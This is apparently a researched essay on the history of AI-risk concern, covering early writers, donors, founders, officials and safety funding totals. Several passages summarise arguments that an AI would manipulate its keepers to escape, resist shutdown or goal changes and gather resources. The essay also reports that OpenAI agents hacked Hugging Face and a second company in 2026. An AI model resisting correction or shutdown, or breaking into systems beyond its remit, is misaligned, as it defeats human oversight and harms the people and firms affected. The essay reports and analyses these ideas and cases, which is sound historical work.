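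### From Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The next generation of writers knew each other's work and often knew each other personally. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first wrote about the subject in print in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's definition in full and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences.

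Vinge asked how anyone could keep such a machine under control. Its makers might lock it up and let it talk only to them. But if it thought a million times faster than they do, a year of its time would pass in about half a minute of theirs, and it could spend years devising "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. They might instead build strict rules into its mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, and that competitors would then build less restricted ones. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. He also thought that competition would drive the technology forward even if every government was afraid of it.

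NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium for which Vinge wrote the paper, so a government agency gave these ideas a platform. But Vinge did not use it to ask for safety research, and he said explicitly that he was not proposing to cut funding for AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as a field, was also worried. In his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, he warned that the slightest accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. Minsky had spent his career trying to build intelligent machines and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dangers.

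By his own account, Yudkowsky found his life's work on page 47 of a book by Vinge. In 1996, at 17, he wrote the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He also posted often to the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's singularity there for two weeks that September. A selection of fifteen posts survives on the website of the economist Robin Hanson's university, including two by Yudkowsky, two by Vinge and four by Hanson. Hanson has never accepted Yudkowsky's view that a machine could race ahead of humanity very suddenly, and the two were still arguing about it in public ten years later.

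The philosopher Nick Bostrom had joined the same list in 1995, and in the 2000s he became an adviser to the institute Yudkowsky founded. Their agreement therefore doesn't count as two independent judgments, though people often cite them together as the two founders of the field.

Some critics of AI safety accept this history. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) objects that a focus on extinction draws attention away from discrimination and other harms that AI is already causing. But he considers the fear of extinction as old as the field of AI, and traces it to Wiener, cybernetics and transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology).

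### What the later writers added

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history by Burden et al. (2023), describes nearly everything before 2000 as speculation. After that, writers began to borrow from decision theory. They modelled an AI system as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

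In 2003 Bostrom published his best-known example, an extremely capable system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more by turning the whole Earth, including the people on it, into a factory, and it has a reason to stop anyone who interferes, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Setting a limit does not obviously help. A system told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite sure that it has counted correctly. If it is 99.9% sure, a recount might make it 99.99% sure. Since nothing else has any value to it, it has an incentive to keep recounting and to turn the planet into a machine for counting.

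Wiener's bottle factory had the same flaw in its instructions, but its owner could stop it once he noticed the mistake. Bostrom's machine would have a reason to prevent its owner from stopping it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the point, arguing that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself in existence, gather resources, improve itself and resist changes to the goal. He had presented much of this argument the previous year at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, so it belongs to the same intellectual lineage, though he worked out the details himself. The institute also dismissed the "robot rebellion" of science fiction and argued that the more plausible danger was a machine's indifference to people, because human survival takes scarce resources.

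Bostrom's orthogonality thesis held that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. It answered a common objection, that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also be wise enough not to want to. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could have without having good goals.

Around the end of 2014, Nate Soares and several colleagues returned to Turing's idea of turning off the power. They imagined a machine with a shutdown button and asked how much the machine should value somebody pressing it. If it values this too little compared with carrying on, it will resist, and if it values this too much, it will try to get the button pressed. If it values the two exactly equally, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly, because it loses nothing by shutting down. Burden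 and his co-authors conclude that all three options are far from ideal.

The merit account would lead us to expect this kind of progress. People raised objections, and the arguments became more precise in response. The arguments also came to depend on the assumption that a future AI system would maximise the expected value of something, which Burden and his co-authors question. Humans are the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, and they do not obviously maximise the expected value of anything, so a future AI system might not either. A competent reader in 2010 could have followed every step and still thought that the conclusion applied to a machine nobody would build.

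The British astronomer Martin Rees began as a sceptic. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he placed Vinge and the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe. He compared belief in the singularity to some Christians' belief in the Rapture, when God is expected to carry the faithful up to heaven. About a decade later Rees co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, including risk from AI, with Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. He may have changed his mind about AI only a little, since the centre also studied other catastrophes. But his reputation was secure and he did not need a donor's approval.

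The arguments had also reached the standard university textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its third edition, which appeared at the end of 2009, discusses Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's proposals for a "friendly" AI. The discussion takes up a few pages out of more than a thousand, but Russell and Norvig were leading members of the field that the arguments criticised, and had little to gain by alarming its students.

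Bostrom brought the arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, found the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden and his co-authors think the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed.

If so, it is hard to say which account the book supports. Most of its arguments had been available for years, so new arguments alone do not explain how readers responded. An Oxford philosopher had now made the case clearly and at length, and famous people had recommended the book. Machine learning had also advanced very quickly since 2012, when large neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images. Merit, prestige and outside events would each lead us to expect interest to grow at about this time.

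### The first patrons

The Singularity Institute came out of a conversation in May 2000 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit best known for promoting nanotechnology. Yudkowsky discussed the plan there with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Atkins's future wife, Sabine Stoeckel. They launched the institute in July, and Atkins and Stoeckel were its first donors. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

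The organised movement therefore had patrons from its first day, but they already belonged to the small circle of people who discussed these ideas, and Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for four years without them. The institute originally set out to build a superintelligence, believing that a friendly one would do enormous good. It later turned from building AI to the dangers, though Burden and his co-authors could not establish exactly when. So an organisation that hoped to build advanced AI did help to develop the ideas, but it had no product to sell, and it became less keen to build AI as it grew more worried about the danger.

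Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006 and kept giving for several years. The first gift would have paid for one or two researchers. Rosenblatt had also raised $100,000 for the perceptron by 1959, when a dollar bought about seven times as much.

Thiel's money nevertheless came at an important time. The institute held its first Singularity Summit that year, and the conference later gave it much of its access to academics and business leaders. Yudkowsky, who was on the institute's staff, also began the Sequences, a series of almost daily blog posts that he continued until 2009. They covered probability, cognitive biases, ethics and AI, and LessWrong began with them as its core. The best evidence from before 2015 for the amplification account is that Thiel's money helped support the writing that created the rationalist community. The money did not cause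 Yudkowsky's concern about the dangers of AI, which dated from about 2000, but without the money he would probably have written less, or more slowly, and the community might have been smaller.

The patron at Oxford was James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers. He funded a new school at the university to study the problems of the twenty-first century, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened as part of it in 2005. The school also supported work on subjects such as ageing and migration, so Martin was hardly campaigning about AI. But his gift gave Bostrom an institute, colleagues and an Oxford affiliation while he was developing *Superintelligence*, and the affiliation surely gave the book some of its authority with the public.

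The field remained tiny. In March 2012 the two institutes were still the only major research centres in the world that worked mainly on existential risk. The Singularity Institute had adopted its first strategic plan only in 2011 and had just started its first donor database, which it would presumably have had earlier if it had been set up to serve powerful interests. It had more peer-reviewed papers due to appear in 2012 than it had published in the previous eleven years combined.

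The field expanded at the very end of the period. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its links with effective altruism grew stronger in 2013, the year the Cambridge centre launched. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, and AI Impacts both started in 2014. By then, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were speaking publicly about the danger.

### Before the AI companies existed

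The three companies that critics most often accuse of inventing the fear arrived late.

| Year | Texts | Donors and organisations | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky's first long treatment of "friendly" AI | Singularity Institute founded; Atkins and Stoeckel its first donors | |
| 2003 | Bostrom's paperclip example | | |
| 2005 | | Future of Humanity Institute opens with support from James Martin's gift | |
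| 2006 | Yudkowsky begins the Sequences | Thiel gives $100,000; first Singularity Summit | |
| 2008 | Omohundro on the drives of goal-seeking systems | | |
| 2009 | Third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook | | |
| 2010 | | | DeepMind founded |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts founded | |
| 2015 | | | OpenAI founded |
| 2021 | | | Anthropic founded |

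Turing gave his radio talk 59 years before DeepMind existed, 64 years before OpenAI and 70 years before Anthropic. Good's lecture appeared in print 51 years before DeepMind existed. So none of these companies invented the ideas. In DeepMind's case, the ideas influenced the company, since its founders met Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit.

Katja Grace's timeline on worldspiritsockpuppet describes coming across the subject before the companies did. The twenty or so people she argued with in 2009 were only the San Francisco Bay Area group, and many more commented on the blogs. In 2008, after reading about Yudkowsky's plans online, she had tried to contact him for a better explanation of why they were good. Later, someone she met in the Bay Area argued that she should put AI ahead of climate change, which she then thought more important. As late as 2014, most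 people around her believed that the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether there was any point in starting early. Her entry for 2015 is the first to mention interest from more prominent people. Grace took part in these events and has a side in the dispute, but the parts of her account that can be checked against other records agree with them.

Donors' money probably also helped bring the arguments to her attention. By 2008 Thiel was helping to pay for the institute that employed Yudkowsky, and the Singularity Summit she attended in 2009 was the institute's event. The money is a much weaker explanation for why she accepted the arguments, since reading about them had not been enough to convince her.

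In the comments under her post, readers accepted the history but doubted that it settled the argument about the companies. One distinguished inventing an idea for hype from using it for hype. Another noted that the leaders of the three biggest AI companies all talk about the risk at least a little, and said one would expect fewer of them to do so if it only harmed their business. The same reader also offered more innocent explanations. People who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to start AI companies, and the companies want to hire researchers who worry about safety. Old documents can't show which explanation is right, because a lecture from the 1950s is no evidence of what a chief executive wanted in 2023.

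The broader form of the invention account, which blames "other powerful interests", is harder to disprove because it does not name anyone. For it to be true, some sponsor must have wanted people to fear thinking machines in the 1950s, and none of the recorded employers of Turing, Wiener and Good is a good candidate. The amplification account holds up better, at least for the years after 2000, when the first donors were people the arguments had already reached and their gifts then helped the arguments reach others. The early gifts were small, and they helped mainly by keeping a few committed writers employed and giving them places to meet undecided people.

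## Testimony: how donors, founders, scientists and officials came to believe

Those early gifts supported writers who later reached people with much more money and power than most of their readers. Several of these people have described how they came to believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Their accounts are most useful when we know what they thought before, whether money or office came before or after they changed their minds, and what they stood to lose by doing so.

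### Three donors

Jaan Tallinn is the clearest case of a donor won over by argument. He had helped to write the software for Skype, which eBay bought in 2005, and was already rich when he came across Yudkowsky's essays online in the late 2000s. According to Mara Hvistendahl's 2019 profile in the Guardian, *Can we stop AI outsmarting humanity?*, he wrote to Yudkowsky, and the two talked for about four hours in a café near San Francisco airport. Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000 only after that conversation. He seems to have known nobody in the movement beforehand, and as a programmer he could judge part of the reasoning for himself. His later investments in DeepMind and Anthropic gave him a financial interest in AI, but public alarm could threaten those companies' growth.

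Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is better documented because he published his doubts first. In May 2012, when he was running GiveWell, he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong and explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought its own plan looked dangerous, since a small mistake in a supposedly friendly set of goals could be disastrous once an all-powerful machine was pursuing them. He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts on the world to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. If people could build very capable AI as a tool, he argued, much of the danger might disappear. He also wrote that the institute had few accomplishments to show for its years of work. LessWrong's readers made the post one of the site's highest-rated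 up to that time.

By 2016 Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, and in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* he explained that he now took the risk very seriously. He had once assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and hadn't bothered to spell them out. He had guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one such reason. He stopped believing that the experts had a good unstated answer after he got to know the researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. This is an unusual kind of conversion by argument, because he was persuaded mostly by the weakness of the replies. It is not the strongest kind, since an expert may also fail to answer a question he thinks is silly.

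Moskovitz and Tuna were already working with GiveWell in 2012, so Karnofsky had access to their money while he was still a critic. The large grants for AI safety came after he changed his mind. But his friends probably influenced him too. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and that Amodei was his future brother-in-law. Living with them gave him expert advice that few donors could get, but it must also have made it harder for him to decide that their worries were unfounded.

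Elon Musk heard about the danger of AI from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk told Hassabis in 2012 that he wanted to settle Mars in case a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list. Musk sat in silence for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon.

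So the book seems to have reinforced a fear that a conversation had started. Musk was also easy to persuade, since he was already planning for the end of the world. The historian Jill Lepore, whom Hedges interviewed in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, argues that science fiction and comic books shaped the early views of Silicon Valley's leaders. Musk's case supports the explanation based on social ties, with some help from the book. It is also the only case here in which an AI company's founder passed the fear on to a future donor, as the invention account would predict, although Hassabis and his co-founder had not invented the fear.

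### The founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg was considering the dangers of AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Around 2000 he worked in New York for an AI start-up run by Ben Goertzel, who moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends by discussing what superintelligent machines might do to humanity. The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm gave him a $10,000 prize for the work after he had written it. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

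Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, met Legg at University College London, where both were doing research. They wanted to build general AI when most investors would not have taken the idea seriously. In *Genius Makers* (2021), Cade Metz describes how they won over Peter Thiel. Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and through it they got into a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis guessed that everyone else there would be pitching a company, so he talked to Thiel about chess. He suggested that the game worked so well because the bishop and the knight were worth about the same but had very different powers. Thiel, a strong player, invited the two men back the next day to pitch, and he became DeepMind's first major investor.

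An event held to discuss the dangers and promise of superintelligence helped finance one of the first companies that tried to build it. Sam Altman, whose statements on the danger have changed over time, later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. The Argument notes that surprisingly many of Yudkowsky's enemies call him an inspiration.

Legg and Hassabis had something to gain by sounding worried about AI in front of Thiel, who was paying for the institute, and Tallinn, who also invested early. Legg's thesis makes it unlikely that he adopted the worry for that reason. Hassabis's early views are harder to date, and he may have picked them up from Legg. The evidence favours the view that arguments within a small circle persuaded Legg, and the friendships explain the company's funding much better than they explain his beliefs.

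Krueger says believers keep building the technology because they see no way to stop the race, and this explanation has some support from inside the industry. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee whom the progressive news site Common Dreams quoted in September 2026, cited the race but also commercial incentives.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. All three had encountered the arguments about losing control of AI by 2019. Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions in 2023, but LeCun did not. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers.

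Hinton had accepted years earlier that superhuman machines could be dangerous, but he did not think the problem was urgent. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 article in The New Yorker, reported a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect such machines before 2070. He was pessimistic about how governments would use them, and he remarked that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

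In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review why he had changed his mind. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 stored far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so it might have a better way of learning than brains do. Digital systems can also pool what they learn. If thousands of copies of a model each study something different, they can quickly share all of it, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. He had also been impressed when a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. He had once thought superhuman AI was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might take 5 to 20.

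Hinton left Google that May, at 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He was close to retirement and so gave up little, but he also had no obvious need for a safety donor's money. He has since put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats. His case suggests that events mattered more, since new models made the danger seem urgent and he interpreted them using an argument he had already accepted.

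Bengio had more to lose, since he led a large institute in Montreal whose people were building the technology. In a Facebook exchange with LeCun in October 2019, Stuart Russell argued that even a machine sent to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. Bengio joined in and asked LeCun to answer the point, but he did not make the problem a priority himself for several more years.

ChatGPT changed that in the winter of 2022–23. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post of August 2023, Bengio asked why he had been so slow. He thought that accepting the danger would have meant doubting the value of his own work, and that researchers like to believe they are doing good. Few people invent an explanation that makes them look worse, so this one deserves some trust. He received an official role and funding only later. The British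 government asked him in November 2023 to chair an international report on AI safety, and Tallinn is among the funders of LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. Events moved him too, and he already knew the arguments.

He and Hinton are old friends, and they went public within about six weeks of each other, so their testimony should carry less weight than that of two independent witnesses.

LeCun watched the same models improve and drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text. He also thinks humans want to dominate because of how they evolved, not because they are intelligent. He expects engineers to build safety into AI step by step, as they did with jet engines. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

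For most of this period Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he now runs a company that is betting on a different kind of AI. If a grant from a safety donor weakens a believer's testimony, these interests weaken his. But a salary cannot explain why he differs from Hinton, who worked for Google through the same decade and changed his mind while still there. The better explanation is that the two men saw the same events but disagree about what language models are.

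### The White House after Mythos

At first, Trump's officials held AI safety in something close to contempt. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained about a "general atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

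A demonstration changed several officials' minds in spring 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that one of them called Anthropic's Mythos model a "red flashing light" and that the model set off days of round-the-clock calls. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared that AI-led attacks could cause havoc in the banking system. The government could judge the model's abilities for itself, because the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120.

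These officials were already in office when they changed their minds, and the change embarrassed them. Axios pointed out that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only two months earlier. Technology companies were also giving generously to Trump, and several of their leaders wanted less oversight. This makes it hard to credit sponsorship with the officials' change of mind.

At first the officials' belief was much narrower than Yudkowsky's. Mythos convinced them that AI could help somebody attack a bank or a water company. Their fear of models that nobody controls grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

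Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes the change to politics. It argues that Trump had noticed public discontent with the technology oligarchs before the midterm elections, and by March 2026 was embracing some regulation in response. That may well explain the measures voters were asking for, but it explains less well why Bessent worried about the banks, or why officials spent months asking people in the industry how the technology worked.

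Trump himself was not persuaded. In May a last-minute call from David Sacks convinced him to scrap an executive order that his staff had spent months negotiating, and he later signed a slimmed-down version. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* adds that he seemed not to know that the word had a specific meaning in AI. His aides had spent months studying the risks, but he was also hearing from Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who all urged light regulation. Events explain the aides' beliefs, but personal access to the president explains much of why policy moved so little.

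### Greg Casar and Congress

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may have directly convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI poses an existential risk. The claim comes from thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports it second-hand and sympathises with the book's cause.

Casar's public record fits the story only loosely. The book came out in September 2025. The following February, in the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, he was alarmed that the Pentagon wanted to use AI to spy on Americans and to kill without a human decision. Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Casar was proposing a ban on superintelligence, but also a tax on AI to pay for a jobs programme, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*. Common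 Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, he demanded a hearing on reports that OpenAI's model had also hacked a second company.

Rep. Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar said that in four years the world had gone from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". Two weeks later he also cited the warnings of Altman and Amodei. He argued in a speech covered by MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that if chief executives were comparing AI to nuclear weapons, the country needed a federal agency like the one it had built for nuclear technology.

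The book probably prepared him and the summer's incidents made him act, as Mowshowitz roughly suggests. The position was also popular. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar told an interviewer that a progressive think tank had found about 70% of Americans in favour of an immediate ban. Because a politician has an interest in votes, it is hard to tell how much the book's argument and the incidents each influenced him.

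Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, recommended the same book in Congress, but it had not converted him, since he had already given a speech about the danger in 2007. At least one AI safety advocate was astonished that the movement had overlooked him for so long. Sherman is an exception among powerful believers because the network apparently had no part in recruiting him.

Most of his colleagues paid attention only after Coxon resigned. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," a policy adviser said in the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Nate Soares used to struggle to get meetings. That month he had arranged to see one representative, and about six came and asked how much time was left.

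At a Senate hearing on rogue AI soon afterwards, several senators worked out part of the argument themselves, according to an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes. They reasoned that if people do not fully understand today's models, and those models build the next ones, people will understand the next ones even less. The observer wanted the senators to be persuaded, so he may have given them too much credit. But if he is right, the argument was simple enough for non-experts to work out once events had made them curious.

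Sanders chose who would explain AI's dangers to senators at a private briefing on 16 September. He invited Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face affair, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. None of them was likely to play down the risks. The day before, Casar had addressed an assembly in Washington that Tegmark's institute organised, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Casar had already announced his bill, so the event did not convert him, but it exposed other politicians to the same case.

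### Those who stayed unpersuaded

Many others share LeCun's skepticism. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out Bostrom's premises before attacking the conclusion. He doubted that intelligence brings as much power as the argument needs, and joked that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. But he conceded that Hawking, Musk and many investors found the argument persuasive, and thought this was a reason to take it seriously.

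He was speaking six years before ChatGPT, but more recent events have not convinced everyone either. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan said the doomers had misread the rogue-agent incidents. When a Republican congressman asked a panel of witnesses whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction, one replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to Rep. Min's office.

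Other people distrust whoever delivers the warning. Republicans on Capitol Hill dismissed the September warnings as a money grab by companies they already disliked, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because they were burning through their investors' money. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to mocking an earlier panel Sanders held with Tegmark. Support from AI companies made the idea harder for some of these people to believe, contrary to a simple amplification account in which powerful backing always helps.

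### How far to trust the stories

People tend to remember a gradual change of mind as a single scene. The story of Musk's silent minute appeared in Isaacson's biography eleven years after the event, and Tallinn's café story appeared in the Guardian after about a decade. Karnofsky's criticisms and Hinton's 2015 remarks deserve more weight because they were public before either man changed his mind. The stories also tend to flatter the person telling them. Being persuaded by an argument one couldn't answer sounds better than picking up a belief from one's housemates, which probably happens more often than people report.

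The witnesses were also not independent of one another. Legg worked with Hassabis, who alarmed Musk. Thiel and Tallinn both gave to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind. These ties also determined who heard the argument early, when hardly anyone outside the circle had. But hearing it from a friendly believer did not guarantee agreement. Tallinn debated the subject with Karnofsky in 2011, and a year later Karnofsky published his attack.

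The worst problem with this testimony is that we know about these people because they became important to the movement. Nobody counted the rich programmers who read Yudkowsky's essays and weren't persuaded, or the guests who left a Singularity Summit unmoved. Thiel, an early patron, did leave a record of turning away. He lost patience with the institute's pessimism, and in lectures in 2025 he said that a modern Antichrist would be somebody who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

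## Grant records: how much was paid, for what, and when

Donors may misremember why they gave, but most have published what they gave and when. The first large sum came from Elon Musk, who took part in the Puerto Rico safety conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in January 2015, the one that later impressed Karnofsky. On 15 January, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Rees had co-founded, announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. FLI invited proposals, and University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* reports nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 that August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

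The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winning teams that would share about $7 million. Some of the awards were small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her project received $49,310. With another $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, it could employ one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Open Philanthropy started a standing programme on AI risk in 2016 and soon became the field's main funder. By 2023 it had given $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors. (Siméon Campos runs an AI safety organisation, so he is describing a world he belongs to.)

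Yearly totals are less certain. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post last updated in January 2025, adds up entries in funders' public databases and counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. The funder's own figure for that year, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million, so a count from the database alone may miss more than half the money. The higher figure includes security work and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and some of the year's grants had probably not reached the public database.

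Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a panel of advisers to recommend grants. Its 2025 round came to $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, the best guide is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, though its figures are often guesses based on public announcements.

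| Year | Donor | Sum for AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk, to FLI | $10M | CSER |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy, to FLI | $1.2M | Good Ventures |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | $30M | Forbes India |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, to FLI | Over $600M on paper, in cryptocurrency | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32M, February to August | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
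| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46M | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2023 | SFF | $30M | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168M by its own count | Coefficient Giving |
| 2024 | SFF | $13.2M | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351M | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | SFF | About $29M | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
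| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1B expected | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | SFF | $30M expected, all causes | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

The 2021 gift was worth less than it appears, because Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI coins that it could not sell all at once without driving down the price. One reader of the LessWrong post guessed that FLI might sell them for half their value and spend the money over ten years. FLI's grants in 2024 came to only about $5 million by the post's estimate. So the gift mattered mostly because it gave FLI money that did not depend on other donors.

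### One funder's share

The shares below are rough divisions of the total, based on the bulletin's figures. They leave out two small funds for which the bulletin gives only one year's figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 74% | $1B | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
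| Macroscopic | $30M | 6% | $100M | 6% |
| SFF | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Others | $16M | 3% | $50M | 3% |

Longview advises rich donors on where to give, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit. Some money appears twice, because these funders give to one another. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own, and its figure for SFF covers all causes. None of this changes the main finding, which supports the critics, that about three-quarters of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 passed through one grant-maker that depends mainly on one couple.

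Donors with no connection to EA have given much less. The Packard Foundation, set up by a founder of Hewlett-Packard, has made two grants totalling $450,000 for meetings between leading scientists from different countries (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

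The growth of the AI budget also makes Zachary Robinson's defence out of date. He said that global health has received much more of EA's money, which was true of the past years he was describing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of just over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, of which AI safety received about a third. In 2026 AI safety alone should pass $1 billion. Global health funding is growing too, and in July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

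### Research posts, think tanks and Congress

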